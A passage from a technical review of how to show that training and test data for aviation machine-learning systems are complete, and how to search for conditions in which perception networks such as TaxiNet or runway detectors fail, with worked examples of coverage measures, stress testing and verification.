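| 10 | 1 | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

Each image has a value for all ten parameters, so it covers 45 pairs and 120 triples. The number of pairs also stays manageable as the ODD grows. Fifty parameters have 30,625 pairs of values but about 9 × 10^34 full combinations. A coverage figure means little unless the developer states t, because the same 10,000 images could cover every pair and almost none of the hypercubes.

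### A covering array worked by hand

A covering array is a list of tests that contains every t-way combination, ideally in as few tests as possible. Take three parameters of the runway detector with two bins each. They have eight full combinations and 12 pairs of values, and four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Sun | Runway | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Dry | Normal |
| 2 | High | Wet | Steep |
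| 3 | Low | Dry | Steep |
| 4 | Low | Wet | Normal |

In any two columns, each of the four possible pairs appears exactly once. Adding contrast as a fourth parameter with two bins doubles the number of full combinations to 16 but requires only one more test. In one of the five tests, all four parameters have their easier value, and in each of the others, exactly one does.

Covering every pair of values for ten parameters with five bins each takes at least 25 tests, because any two parameters have 25 pairs of values. A simple construction takes 45. It starts with a standard array of 25 tests for five parameters, in which every pair appears once, and copies the five columns to make ten. This misses only the pairs where a column and its copy take different values. Another 20 tests cover these, each setting the first five parameters to one bin and the last five to a different one.

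Pairwise testing can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. None of the four tests in the smaller array combines a low sun, a wet runway and a steep approach, so a detector that failed only in that combination would pass all four. The 45 tests in the larger array also miss most triples, covering at most 5,400 of the 15,000, or 36 per cent.

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites evidence that testing combinations of two to four inputs can find more than 90 per cent of software failures. It also notes that some faults involve more inputs than the tested combinations include, and that testers usually supplement covering arrays with other techniques, such as random sampling. The 90 per cent figure may not apply to neural networks. A conventional program often fails because a few inputs together trigger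 a faulty branch. A runway detector might fail because haze, distance, a wet surface and a low sun each degrade the image slightly, even though no two or three of them would be enough to cause the failure.

Parameters can also depend on each other, so an array may include a test that the ODD excludes, such as one with a runway 6 kilometres away in 2 kilometres of visibility. That test also covers 44 other pairs, so a developer who deletes it has to include those pairs in other tests.

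### Measuring the coverage of existing data

The same idea works for images that a developer already has. Combinatorial coverage is the share of valid t-way combinations that appear in a dataset. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that developers must first divide continuous parameters into bins, and that the method relies on set theory instead of probability. A pair of values with one example therefore counts the same as a pair with 5,000. The measure helps show how complete a dataset is, but not how representative it is.

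Developers can also compare two datasets. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses set difference coverage to do this. In one form, it is the share of the combinations in dataset A that dataset B lacks:

|A_t \ B_t| / |A_t|

Here A_t and B_t are the sets of t-way combinations in the two datasets, and A_t \ B_t contains those that are only in A. Suppose an airline's flight and weather records contain 900 of the 1,125 pairs, and the training images lack 90 of those 900. The difference is 10 per cent, and the developer can search the archive for the 90 missing pairs. The paper also cites earlier work in which a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model.

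*Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* applies the method to camera images through a domain model, which describes the features a scene can contain. It uses combinations of these features to design a test set and to find what an existing dataset lacks. Chandrasekaran, Lanus and colleagues (2024), from Virginia Tech and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, review uses of combinatorial coverage throughout the life of a machine-learning system.

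Measuring coverage this way depends on accurate records of the conditions in each image, because a wrong record counts the image towards the wrong pairs. Letting a model describe the images is one way to avoid needing these records. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) apply combinatorial testing to the latent space of generative models, the numbers from which such a model produces an image. Their tests were more diverse than those of existing methods and better at targeting rare inputs that reveal faults. However, a latent variable need not correspond to any ODD parameter, so covering all the latent combinations would not show that a dataset covers the ODD. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) notes that the use of combinatorial coverage in deep learning has been criticised.

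### Geometric and density measures

Two nearly identical conditions can fall into different bins, while quite different ones can share a bin. Geometric measures use distances instead of bins. Hirschle and co-authors compared several of these measures in a 2024 conference paper on generating synthetic data, which Stefani and colleagues summarise.

The convex hull of the samples gives a clear boundary, but it ignores how densely the samples fill the interior, and it scales poorly. In a box-shaped ODD with ten parameters, the hull of 1,024 images, one at each vertex, would fill the whole ODD even though none of the images showed an ordinary approach. If every image instead came from the middle 90 per cent of each parameter's range, the hull could fill at most 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, of the volume.

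Another measure draws a sphere around each sample and treats everything inside it as covered. The result depends heavily on the radius and can exceed 100 per cent, for example when spheres near the edge of the ODD extend beyond it. In ten dimensions, halving the radius divides the volume of each sphere by 1,024. Even a sphere that touches every face of a ten-dimensional cube fills only 0.25 per cent of it.

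Hirschle and co-authors propose kernel density estimation as a more scalable way to find sparse regions. It replaces each sample with a smooth bump and averages the bumps:

f̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ_i K_h(x − x_i)

Here x_i is one of n samples, K_h is the bump and h is its width. A low value of f̂(x) means that the dataset contains few examples near condition x. The width has a similar effect to the radius of the spheres, since wide bumps hide gaps and narrow ones make most of the ODD look empty. Every distance-based method also needs a way to compare 1 kilometre of visibility with 1 degree of roll, and has difficulty with unordered parameters such as surface type.

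### Modelling how parameters depend on one another

A sparse region may be a gap in the data or a combination that almost never happens. Separating the two requires an estimate of how often values occur together. A copula provides one by keeping each parameter's own distribution apart from the dependence between them:

F(x_1, …, x_d) = C(F_1(x_1), …, F_d(x_d))

F is the joint distribution function, each F_i describes a single parameter, and C is the copula. A vine copula builds C from models that each cover two parameters, some of them conditional on other parameters. A full vine needs 45 models for ten parameters and 1,225 for fifty. According to Stefani and colleagues, Höhndorf and co-authors (2024) combined vine copulas with subset simulation, a method for estimating small failure probabilities, to concentrate testing on realistic combinations.

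Copulas are least certain about rare combinations. Suppose two parameters each fall below some limit in 1 per cent of landings. If they were independent, both would do so in 0.01 per cent. One version of a common model, the Clayton copula, is

C(u, v) = 1 / (1/u + 1/v − 1)

where u and v are the two marginal frequencies. With both at 0.01, it gives 0.50 per cent. This model makes the dependence strongest at low values. Reversing it, so that the dependence is strongest at high values, gives only 0.02 per cent. Both versions have the same overall rank correlation, yet their estimates for the rare combination differ by a factor of 25. A developer with few records of such landings may be unable to tell which version is right.

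Stefani and colleagues add that a copula does not reduce the number of parameters. If the authority wants a test for every combination of bins, however unlikely, the list is no shorter. The copula helps if the authority accepts leaving out combinations with negligible probability, or if the developer wants to test the likelier ones first. They also warn against treating a correlation as a cause. For example, records from one airport might show steep approaches only in good visibility because of a local procedure. Excluding steep approaches in mist on that basis would be a mistake for the rest of the fleet.

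### The ForMuLA proposal

In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published the ForMuLA report on formal methods for machine learning. Stefani and colleagues consider it the closest earlier equivalent of a completeness check. It proposes dividing the ODD into subspaces and verifying that each contains enough examples, using techniques such as Latin hypercube sampling to help. Latin hypercube sampling divides each parameter's range into as many equal strips as there are samples, then places one sample in each strip.

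A Latin hypercube spreads the samples evenly over each parameter but does not guarantee that every combination is sampled. With 100 samples, each of a parameter's five bins receives exactly 20, but on average about 7 of the 1,125 pairs of bins remain empty by chance. The covering array covers every pair with 45 tests. Stefani and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms, and add that ForMuLA does not specify how fine the subspaces should be. ForMuLA's case study combined only the mission pattern with the operating environment, and the result was judged by looking at a plot.

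### The German Aerospace Center's method

Stefani and colleagues turn the idea of subspaces into a procedure with five steps. The examples here apply it to the runway detector.

1. **Grouping.** The developer merges parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and checks that this does not hide a difference that matters for safety. Merging precipitation with surface state would fail the check. A wet runway under a clear sky could fall into the same bin as one in the rain, and the case of low sun on a wet runway would disappear.
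2. **Dependency analysis.** The developer separates relationships that follow from physics or geometry from those that only data can reveal. The sun's elevation follows from the date, time and place, while the relationship between precipitation and contrast requires measurements.
3. **Constraints.** Known relationships become rules that remove impossible or irrelevant combinations. Statistical relationships can remove unlikely ones only with the authority's agreement.
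4. **Binning.** The developer divides each parameter into bins, with smaller bins where a change in the parameter matters more for safety.
5. **Coverage testing.** The developer divides the number of required combinations that contain at least one data point by the total number required. The result must be 1. If it is lower, the missing combinations become new test scenarios, and the developer repeats the calculation after running them.

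Stefani and colleagues keep any combination whose relevance is uncertain. When bins are wide, this can cancel the benefit of a constraint. For example, the earlier rule that the runway must be no farther away than the visibility removes none of the 25 combinations when distance and visibility are each divided into five equal bins. Even the combination of the farthest distance bin (4,856 to 6,000 metres) and the lowest visibility bin (2,000 to 5,600 metres) stays on the list, because part of it satisfies the rule. One example at a distance of 5,000 metres in 5,500 metres of visibility would then count as covering that whole combination.

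The method does not cover purely categorical parameters, such as surface type, unless the developer can order their values, for example by converting times of day to light levels.

### The VerticalCAS case

Stefani and colleagues tried the method on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. They treated its five state variables as the ODD and skipped the grouping step because there were so few variables.

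| State variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,500 to +1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to +3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical rate | −3,200 to +3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 values | 9 | 1 |
| Combinations | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

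The other aircraft's vertical rate has a single bin because that aircraft flies level in the scenarios. The previous advisory also has a single bin because it does not describe the geometry of the encounter.

Two constraints then shortened the list further. The first removes altitude differences too large to close in the time left. Two aircraft are in conflict if they are within 100 feet of each other vertically at the closest approach, and the aircraft can close the gap at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. With τ seconds left, the largest relevant difference in feet is therefore

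h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 × τ)

At 10 seconds this is 633 feet, and from about 26 seconds it includes the whole range. The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. The results were:

| | Before the constraints | After the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 192,000 | 76,416 |
| Combinations covered | 6,455 | 2,001 |
| Coverage | 3.36% | 2.62% |

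The dataset had 1.97 million rows, an average of about 305 for each covered combination. Its size alone would not have shown that more than 96 per cent of the combinations were empty. Stefani and colleagues expected low coverage because earlier projects had produced the scenarios for other purposes. Applying the constraints reduced coverage because the old scenarios concentrated on the less relevant encounters. The constraints kept 40 per cent of all combinations but only 31 per cent of the covered ones.

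Most of the reduction came from collapsing two variables, which divided the number of combinations by 288, while the constraints divided it by 2.5. Both variables matter. The previous advisory is an input to the system, so the system's advice may differ for the same geometry, yet a single run with one of the nine values now counts as covering all nine. Holding the other aircraft level removes every encounter in which it climbs or descends. If it could also climb or descend, the two aircraft could close the gap at up to 6,400 feet per minute, and the limit at 10 seconds would rise from 633 to 1,167 feet. Stefani and colleagues give the more general formula but do not apply it here.

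The second constraint is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the method discards no safety-relevant combination. Suppose one's own aircraft is 500 feet below the other and descending, with 20 seconds left. The constraint excludes this encounter because the aircraft are moving apart. But if the system wrongly advised a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft would rise about 500 feet in that time and reach the other's altitude. The second constraint assumes that the vertical rate stays the same, even though the first allows it to change. Tests of an advisory system should include encounters that become dangerous only if the system gives bad advice.

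VerticalCAS is also an easier case than a camera system because it receives state variables, so a bin describes the input closely. Images in one bin of the runway detector can differ widely, so a result on one image is weak evidence about the rest. Stefani and colleagues accept that covering a bin shows only that someone tested there, not that the model behaved correctly. A camera system therefore needs a minimum number of approaches in each combination. If the minimum were 300 for each of the 1,125 pairs, a balanced plan of 7,500 approaches would be enough, because every approach counts towards 45 pairs. Crews or a simulator would have to be able to produce every approach in the plan.

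### What the MLEAP project tested

Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the MLEAP project for EASA between 2022 and 2024. They looked for methods that applicants could use to show that their data are complete and representative. The final report has a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily EASA's, so an applicant cannot treat a method as acceptable just because they tried it in MLEAP.

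According to conference slides from EASA (2024), the team found more than 80 methods and selected about 20 to test, first on simple public datasets and then on data from three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. The damage photographs are the closest to runway images, because in both a model must locate something in the picture.

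#### Methods that examine the data

One method searches for maximal uncovered patterns, which are the most general combinations of parameter values with too few examples. If a dataset with ten parameters and five bins each contained no snow, a list of its empty hypercubes would have at least 1,953,125 entries, while this method would report one pattern, "snow, with any other values". The team found the method inherently useful for completeness, but tested it mostly on simple datasets. It suits a small number of parameters with distinct categories, and its results depend on the minimum number of examples chosen.

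The team also used principal component analysis, which compresses many variables into a few so that the data can be plotted as a cloud of points. The collision-avoidance data came from lookup tables that contain the complete ODD, yet the plot showed a strong imbalance towards sharper manoeuvres, and the team questioned whether such a dataset was representative. For the damage photographs, it compared the original set with one enlarged by adding altered copies of existing images (data augmentation). The enlarged set had a denser cloud that covered a smaller area. In its slides, the team interpreted the higher density as greater completeness and the smaller area as lower representativeness. This is debatable because under EASA's definition a smaller area would suggest lower completeness, and extra copies of similar images do not cover new conditions.

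Cleanlab, an open-source tool, searched for individual images with problems. Among 60,000 handwritten digits, it flagged 2,602 outliers, 722 near duplicates and 120 labelling errors. Among the 3,659 training photographs of dents, it flagged 284 as blurry, 143 as near duplicates and none as too dark or too light. The lack of dark photographs is good if the ODD requires well-lit ones, but it is a gap if inspectors will use the system in dim hangars.

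The tool's results also show that there were only 28 training, 6 validation and 3 test photographs of lightning damage, a shortage that a search for faulty images would not reveal. Even if a model found the damage in all three test photographs, its true miss rate could be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

#### Methods that examine the model

Neuron coverage records which parts of a network respond to the data. If many neurons stay inactive, the data may be incomplete, or the network may be larger than necessary. On the damage photographs, the activation pattern was the same with and without augmentation, so the team concluded that the model had learned nothing from the added images. The method requires access to the network's internal values, so it suits a developer's own model better than a supplier's.

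Other measures describe how a model separates its classes, for example by comparing its confidence in its first and second guesses. On handwritten digits, they produced a clear boundary region and a list of easily confused pairs, such as 1 and 6. On the damage photographs, they showed no identifiable region, perhaps because the task was detection instead of classification. Runway detection would probably have the same problem. For speech, the team tried four ways of converting recordings into lists of numbers for comparison, and none captured the meaning of the words.

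#### Corner cases and the main finding

EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, an executive summary, treats corner cases partly as a question of robustness and rates statistical testing as suitable for exploring them. Formal methods, which prove properties of a model mathematically, could complement this testing, though most of what they can prove applies only near particular inputs. The report reserves field trials and similar methods for very specific catastrophic scenarios. In one experiment, the MLEAP team changed the speed of air traffic recordings and compared transcription errors for three accents, which amounts to testing pairs of speed and accent.

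The MLEAP project found that no method or tool was sufficient on its own. Most of those tested were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness, and all needed expert analysis. MLEAP therefore recommends using the ODD to specify what data to collect before training, then using the trained model's behaviour to find where the dataset needs correcting.

### Work since MLEAP

Stefani and colleagues' method covers the first of these directions and replaces visual judgement with a number and a list. They leave larger ODDs, bins based on measured criticality, and coverage of the model's internal representations to future work. They also describe a 2025 proposal by Schäfer and Cichon for automated driving, which divides the ODD into small "micro-ODDs" and builds the argument for completeness up from them. It represents objects as generic volumes, so developers do not have to list every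 kind.

Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, from Bosch and the University of Kassel, combine requirements and data to find what a perception dataset for cars lacks, and fill the gaps with synthetic images.

Measuring coverage identifies untested combinations but doesn't show which ones to test first. After the constraints were applied, VerticalCAS still had 74,415 untested combinations, and the coverage calculation gives them all the same weight. Some may almost never occur, while others may be both common and difficult. Sampling according to expected use would put the common ones first, but the model may fail in a rare one, and developers can only find that out by running the model.

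## Searching for combinations that make the model fail

A coverage measure lists the combinations of conditions that nobody has tested. In a failure search, engineers run the model to look for combinations in which it fails, and they usually choose each test based on earlier results. The model can still fail in a combination that has been covered, because a test image with a low sun may have the glare beside the runway instead of on it.

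### The search problem

Let x be the parameter values for one test, such as a distance of 3 kilometres and a sun elevation of 4 degrees. A simulator g turns x into an image, the model f turns the image into an output, and a score ρ measures how far the result is from a failure:

x → g(x) → f(g(x)) → ρ(x)

A negative score means that the model has failed. If an aircraft has to taxi within 1.5 metres of the centre line, the score for a whole run could be

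ρ = 1.5 − max_t |e_t|

where e_t is the aircraft's sideways distance from the line at time t. A run that strays by 1.2 metres scores 0.3 and one that strays by 4 metres scores −2.5, so a search can tell that the first run came close to failing. A runway detector that reports only "found" or "missed" gives no such warning. Developers can score its confidence instead, or the overlap between its box and the true one, but some misses occur without any gradual decline in either.

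*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how probable failure is. A search can achieve the first aim but help little with the other two, for example if it finds failures only on approaches that no pilot would fly.

### Random sampling and the TaxiNet failures

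Random sampling is the baseline. It draws each test from a fixed distribution and ignores earlier results. If failures have probability p, the first one takes 1/p runs on average, and after n runs the relative standard error of the estimated probability is

√((1 − p) / (n × p))

For a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, reducing this error to 10 per cent takes about a million runs. If each run simulates 30 seconds of taxiing in real time, a million runs take 347 days.

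Random sampling is enough to find failures when they are common. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that tracks the centre line using a camera on the wing. They varied six parameters: two for the starting position, and one each for heading, cloud type, rain and time of day. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the line, so they required it to come within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. In more than 4,000 random runs in the flight simulator X-Plane, it met the requirement in only 55.2 per cent and left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

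Plotting the scores against each parameter revealed several causes of failure. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. The aircraft also veered off the runway 1,350 to 1,500 metres from the start, where a second runway crosses the first and the markings disappear. TaxiNet did badly on clear afternoons too, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. The aircraft's own shadow entered the image shortly after noon, and when the researchers repeated the runs with shadows switched off, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. When they gave the steering controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, every failing case they retested passed, so the fault lay in the perception.

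Clear afternoons are common, so they would count as nominal under the rarity definition. A developer who tested only edge and corner cases could have missed this failure.

Fremont and colleagues then trained new versions of the network on the same number of images as the original, chosen in different ways:

| Training images | Runs meeting the requirement | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
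| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions from the test scenario | 82% | 3.9% |
| The same conditions, spread more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images from the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

The last distribution was written by hand, but an algorithm can learn a similar one. The cross-entropy method runs a batch of tests, keeps those with the worst results, shifts the sampling distribution towards them and repeats. After about 1,200 runs on the second network in the table, the learned distribution had 79 per cent of its probability on starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, around the intersection.

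Finding a failure did not always lead to a better network. The version trained with extra intersection images did worse than the two other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, the researchers enlarged the second network's training set by 20 per cent. Adding images from general conditions raised its success rate from 82 to 85 per cent, but adding images of the intersection lowered it to 73 per cent. A developer therefore has to repeat the search after retraining, including in conditions where the old network worked.

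### Surrogate-guided search

A surrogate is a cheap statistical model that predicts the result of a test without running the simulator. The search alternates between the two:

1. Run the simulator for a few combinations and record which ones fail.
2. Fit the surrogate, which gives an estimated failure probability and an uncertainty for every untested combination.
3. Use these estimates to choose the next combinations.
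4. Run them, add the results and fit the surrogate again.

Moss and colleagues use a Gaussian process as the surrogate. It predicts similar results for similar conditions, and its uncertainty grows with distance from the tested points. In each round they choose three new points to test. The first is where the surrogate is most uncertain. The second is near the predicted boundary between success and failure, where the estimated failure probability f̂ is 0.5 and f̂ × (1 − f̂) is therefore greatest. They draw the third from the predicted failure region, favouring conditions that are likely in service.

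All three kinds of point are necessary. The researchers did 90 runs on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions. A search that used only the boundary rule tended to concentrate on one region, and its estimate of the failure probability was off by 94 per cent on average. With all three rules, the average error was 3.6 per cent.

Moss and colleagues also tested a prototype runway detector on X-Plane images, varying the glide slope from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. A run counted as a failure if the detector missed the runway. The search found 571 failures in 999 runs, whereas random sampling from the expected conditions would have found about six. The estimated failure probability settled at 0.58 per cent after just over 400 runs. They reported that the method was already supplementing certification work with the FAA on an autonomous cargo aircraft.

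The search deliberately chose difficult conditions, so the 571 failures do not mean that the detector misses the runway 57 per cent of the time. Some of those conditions may be outside a particular system's ODD. For example, the ODD for the runway detector with ten parameters includes only approach angles from 1.8 to 5.2 degrees.

Moss and colleagues stress that the 0.58 per cent depends on how often each condition occurs in service. They assumed that glide slopes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. Under that assumption, a detector that failed only above 4.5 degrees would fail in 0.13 per cent of cases. If the standard deviation were 0.75 degrees, the same detector would fail in 2.3 per cent of cases, 17 times as many.

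Searching ten parameters is also much harder than searching two. Moss and colleagues calculated the failure probability by evaluating the surrogate on a grid of 500 by 500 points, or 250,000. An equally fine grid in ten dimensions would have about 10^27 points, so they recommend other sampling methods for larger problems. The time needed to fit a Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of runs, so fitting one to ten times as many runs takes about 1,000 times as long. The researchers suggest adding roll, time of day, weather and different airports, but their published result covers none of these.

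### NASA's SYSAI study

*Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues, applies a surrogate to a taxiing system like TaxiNet. The system used a wing camera, a neural network and a simple steering controller, all connected to X-Plane. The surrogate tool, SYSAI, divides the parameter space into regions with a simple model in each, and concentrates new tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. It then describes the boundary with geometric shapes that engineers can read.

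| Parameters varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Starting position and heading | A region of safe starting values, outside which the aircraft could leave the runway |
| Image brightness and contrast | Large deviations in over-exposed images, with a curved boundary between good and bad settings |
| Time of day | High success from about 9 am to 1 pm, then a sharp drop as the wing's shadow fell on the runway |
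| Position of a black square 10 pixels wide, representing dirt on the lens | Little effect in most positions, but large deviations near the horizon and near the front wheel |

An extra parameter was proposed earlier for the runway detector, the share of the lens covered by dirt, but the dirt experiment suggests that it would not be enough. The same speck could be harmless in one corner and serious at the horizon, where a distant runway appears. The ODD would also need to specify where the dirt is, or the developer would have to test the worst position for each size.

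The NASA team using SYSAI and Fremont and colleagues, who tested TaxiNet, both identified shadows as a cause of afternoon failures. But both teams used the X-Plane simulator, so their agreement is weak evidence about real shadows. Their success rates are not comparable, because the NASA team allowed a deviation of 40 feet (12 metres) in the time-of-day experiment, while Fremont and colleagues allowed 1.5 metres.

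Someone also has to check the failures that an automatic search reports. In the brightness and contrast experiment, most failed runs ended with the aircraft veering off to the left, but one ended at the start of the runway because the engine had run out of fuel, which had nothing to do with the camera.

Each run in that experiment processed 1,500 consecutive images. He and colleagues describe the number of runs as very low but give no total, so readers cannot compare SYSAI's efficiency with that of random sampling. He and Schumann later extended SYSAI to support EASA's assurance objectives and combined it with a monitor that runs while the aircraft taxis.

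### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures build up over several seconds, so a search over starting conditions alone may miss them. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls how the environment disturbs the system at each step, and it receives the highest reward for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure.

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied this method to a small taxiing network. A simulated Cessna 208B taxied at 5 metres per second and took one image per second, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. In 400 ordinary runs under four cloud conditions, the aircraft stayed within about 1 metre of the centre line after 20 seconds.

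The researchers then allowed the algorithm to change every pixel by up to δ, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Choosing 128 pixel values at each step would have made the search enormous. Instead, a verification tool called Marabou calculated the pattern that changed the steering most for a given δ, so the algorithm had to choose only the size and direction of the change. Its reward for each step was

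- log p(a) for a disturbance a, where p(a) is larger for smaller disturbances
- 0 on reaching a failure, defined as 10 metres from the centre line
- a large penalty for ending a run without a failure, which increased with the remaining distance to one

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable sequence of disturbances has the highest total. The researchers searched for it with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences and explores the promising branches more often. The table shows the results when every disturbance had the maximum size and the algorithm chose only its direction. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a more probable sequence.

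| Largest pixel change | Images until failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.027 | No failure found | – |
| 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 |
| 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 |
| 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 |

With a limit of 0.040, pushing the aircraft left at every step was enough to take it off the taxiway. With a limit of 0.035 it was not, but the algorithm found that steering right and then sharply left would do so. The researchers also tried 5,000 random patterns at each step and applied the worst one. With the same limit of 0.035, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres.

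In the failure sequence, the aircraft crossed the centre line in the gap between two painted dashes, where the network's output was easiest to change. When the researchers replayed the disturbances from other starting points, the aircraft reached the edge only if it crossed in a gap. Engineers can follow up this result by testing the network on worn or missing dashes.

The log-likelihoods do not measure how often these disturbances would occur in service. Julian and colleagues assumed that the disturbances in successive images are independent, but a shadow or skid mark may stay in view for several seconds, which makes a run of similar disturbances more likely than that assumption implies. However, a pattern calculated to cause the greatest steering error is only one of many with the same maximum pixel change, so it may almost never occur. EASA would probably treat such calculated patterns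 as adversarial cases, separately from edge and corner cases.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation estimates a small probability by dividing the path to failure into stages. Let F be the set of failures and F_1, F_2 and F_3 larger sets around it, each containing the next. Then

P(F) = P(F_1) × P(F_2 | F_1) × P(F_3 | F_2) × P(F | F_3)

where P(F_2 | F_1) is the probability of reaching F_2 for a test that is already in F_1. Suppose a runway detector fails when its position estimate is more than 30 metres wrong. The intermediate thresholds below are invented, and in practice the algorithm sets each one so that about a tenth of the runs exceed it.

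| Stage | Where the runs are drawn from | Share that goes further | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All permitted conditions | 0.1 exceed 5 m | 0.1 |
| 2 | Conditions with an error above 5 m | 0.1 exceed 11 m | 0.01 |
| 3 | Conditions with an error above 11 m | 0.1 exceed 19 m | 0.001 |
| 4 | Conditions with an error above 19 m | 0.1 exceed 30 m | 0.0001 |

The first stage uses ordinary random sampling. With 1,000 runs, the worst 100 become the starting points for the second stage. The algorithm slightly changes the conditions of each and runs the simulator again. It rejects any change that brings the error back below 5 metres, and accepts the others with a probability that depends on how common the new conditions are in service. *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation* (2016) illustrates these steps, using the Metropolis-Hastings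 algorithm to accept or reject changes.

The 100 starting points already have results, so each later stage needs 900 new runs, and the four stages need 3,700 in total. Ordinary random sampling would find an average of 0.37 failures in that many runs. If the runs within each stage were independent, the relative standard error would be about 19 per cent. Random sampling would need about 278,000 runs to match that precision. The real error is larger because each new test is similar to the one it came from. Errors also compound across stages. If the true share at every stage were 0.12 instead of 0.1, the failure probability would be 0.00021, about twice the estimate.

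The method needs a graded score, because a result of only "found" or "missed" leaves no room for intermediate thresholds. It can also overlook a failure that appears suddenly. Suppose the detector's error grows gradually in haze, while a particular shadow causes an immediate error of 40 metres in 0.05 per cent of approaches. There is a 61 per cent chance that none of the first 1,000 runs includes the shadow. In that case, the later stages would concentrate on haze and the estimated failure probability would be near 0.0001, although the probability of failure from the shadow alone is 0.0005.

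Aviation engineers have used subset simulation mainly for systems described by a few physical quantities. Mumm, Löbl and Holzapfel (2016), in *Failure Probability Analysis of an Automatic Landing System*, studied a system for small aircraft, for which EASA limits the probability of events such as abnormal contact with the runway. Höhndorf, Wang and colleagues, in *Integration of Vine Copula Dependence Structures into Subset Simulation*, considered accident probabilities of 1 in 100 million or lower, which would take at least eight stages with a probability of 0.1 each. They modelled the dependence between contributing factors with vine copulas. At such small probabilities, the result may depend more on the choice of copula than on the number of runs.

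### Verification with generated images

A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, tried to prove that the taxiing network from the stress-testing study keeps the aircraft on the runway. They could not check every possible image, so they replaced the camera with a second network that generates images.

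The generator was trained on 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of runway. Its inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent other variation, such as which part of a painted dash is in view. Joining the generator to the taxiing network gives a network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which is small enough for existing verification tools.

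The researchers divided the range of positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool calculated the smallest and largest steering angles the network could produce. From these they worked out every cell that the aircraft might reach in the next step. Let U(c) be 1 if an aircraft in cell c might eventually leave the runway, and 0 if it cannot. Cells beyond the runway's edge have U = 1, and for the others

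U(c) = max U(c′)

where the maximum is over all cells c′ that the aircraft might reach from c. The calculation includes some movements that are impossible in practice, so a value of 1 is inconclusive, while a value of 0 is a guarantee.

The aircraft was safe from any position on the runway as long as its heading error was reasonably small. If it started with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reached a small region around the centre line within 16 seconds and stayed there.

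The guarantee is consistent with the failures that Julian and colleagues found, because it applies only to images that the generator can produce, and those do not include their disturbances. Katz and colleagues measured how closely the generator could reproduce each training image, but that comparison cannot reveal conditions absent from the training images. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs because extreme values often produced images with visible faults. They left other weather and times of day to future work.

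*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes this use of a generator as the state of the art for image-based controllers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still uses a taxiing network with the same speed and steering law as one of its case studies. The approach has therefore been developed for several years on a simple taxiing task, but its results do not apply to a runway detector that receives colour images of 512 by 512 pixels.

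### From single images to whole flights

A wrong output for one image may have no effect on the flight. In the stress test, even the strongest disturbances had to continue for 11 images before the aircraft left the taxiway. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 therefore evaluate a model by what happens to the aircraft over a series of images.

The error rate for single images can be a poor guide to the chance of missing many images in a row. Suppose a detector misses the runway in 0.58 per cent of images, and a failure means missing it for two seconds, or 12 consecutive images. If misses were independent, the chance of a failure in a given two-second period would be about 1 in 10^27. If one condition, such as a steep approach, caused all 12 misses, the chance could be as high as 0.58 per cent.

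*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses part of this problem for TaxiNet. It divides Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and estimates separate error probabilities for each group, whereas earlier work used one set for all images. It then calculates the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line.

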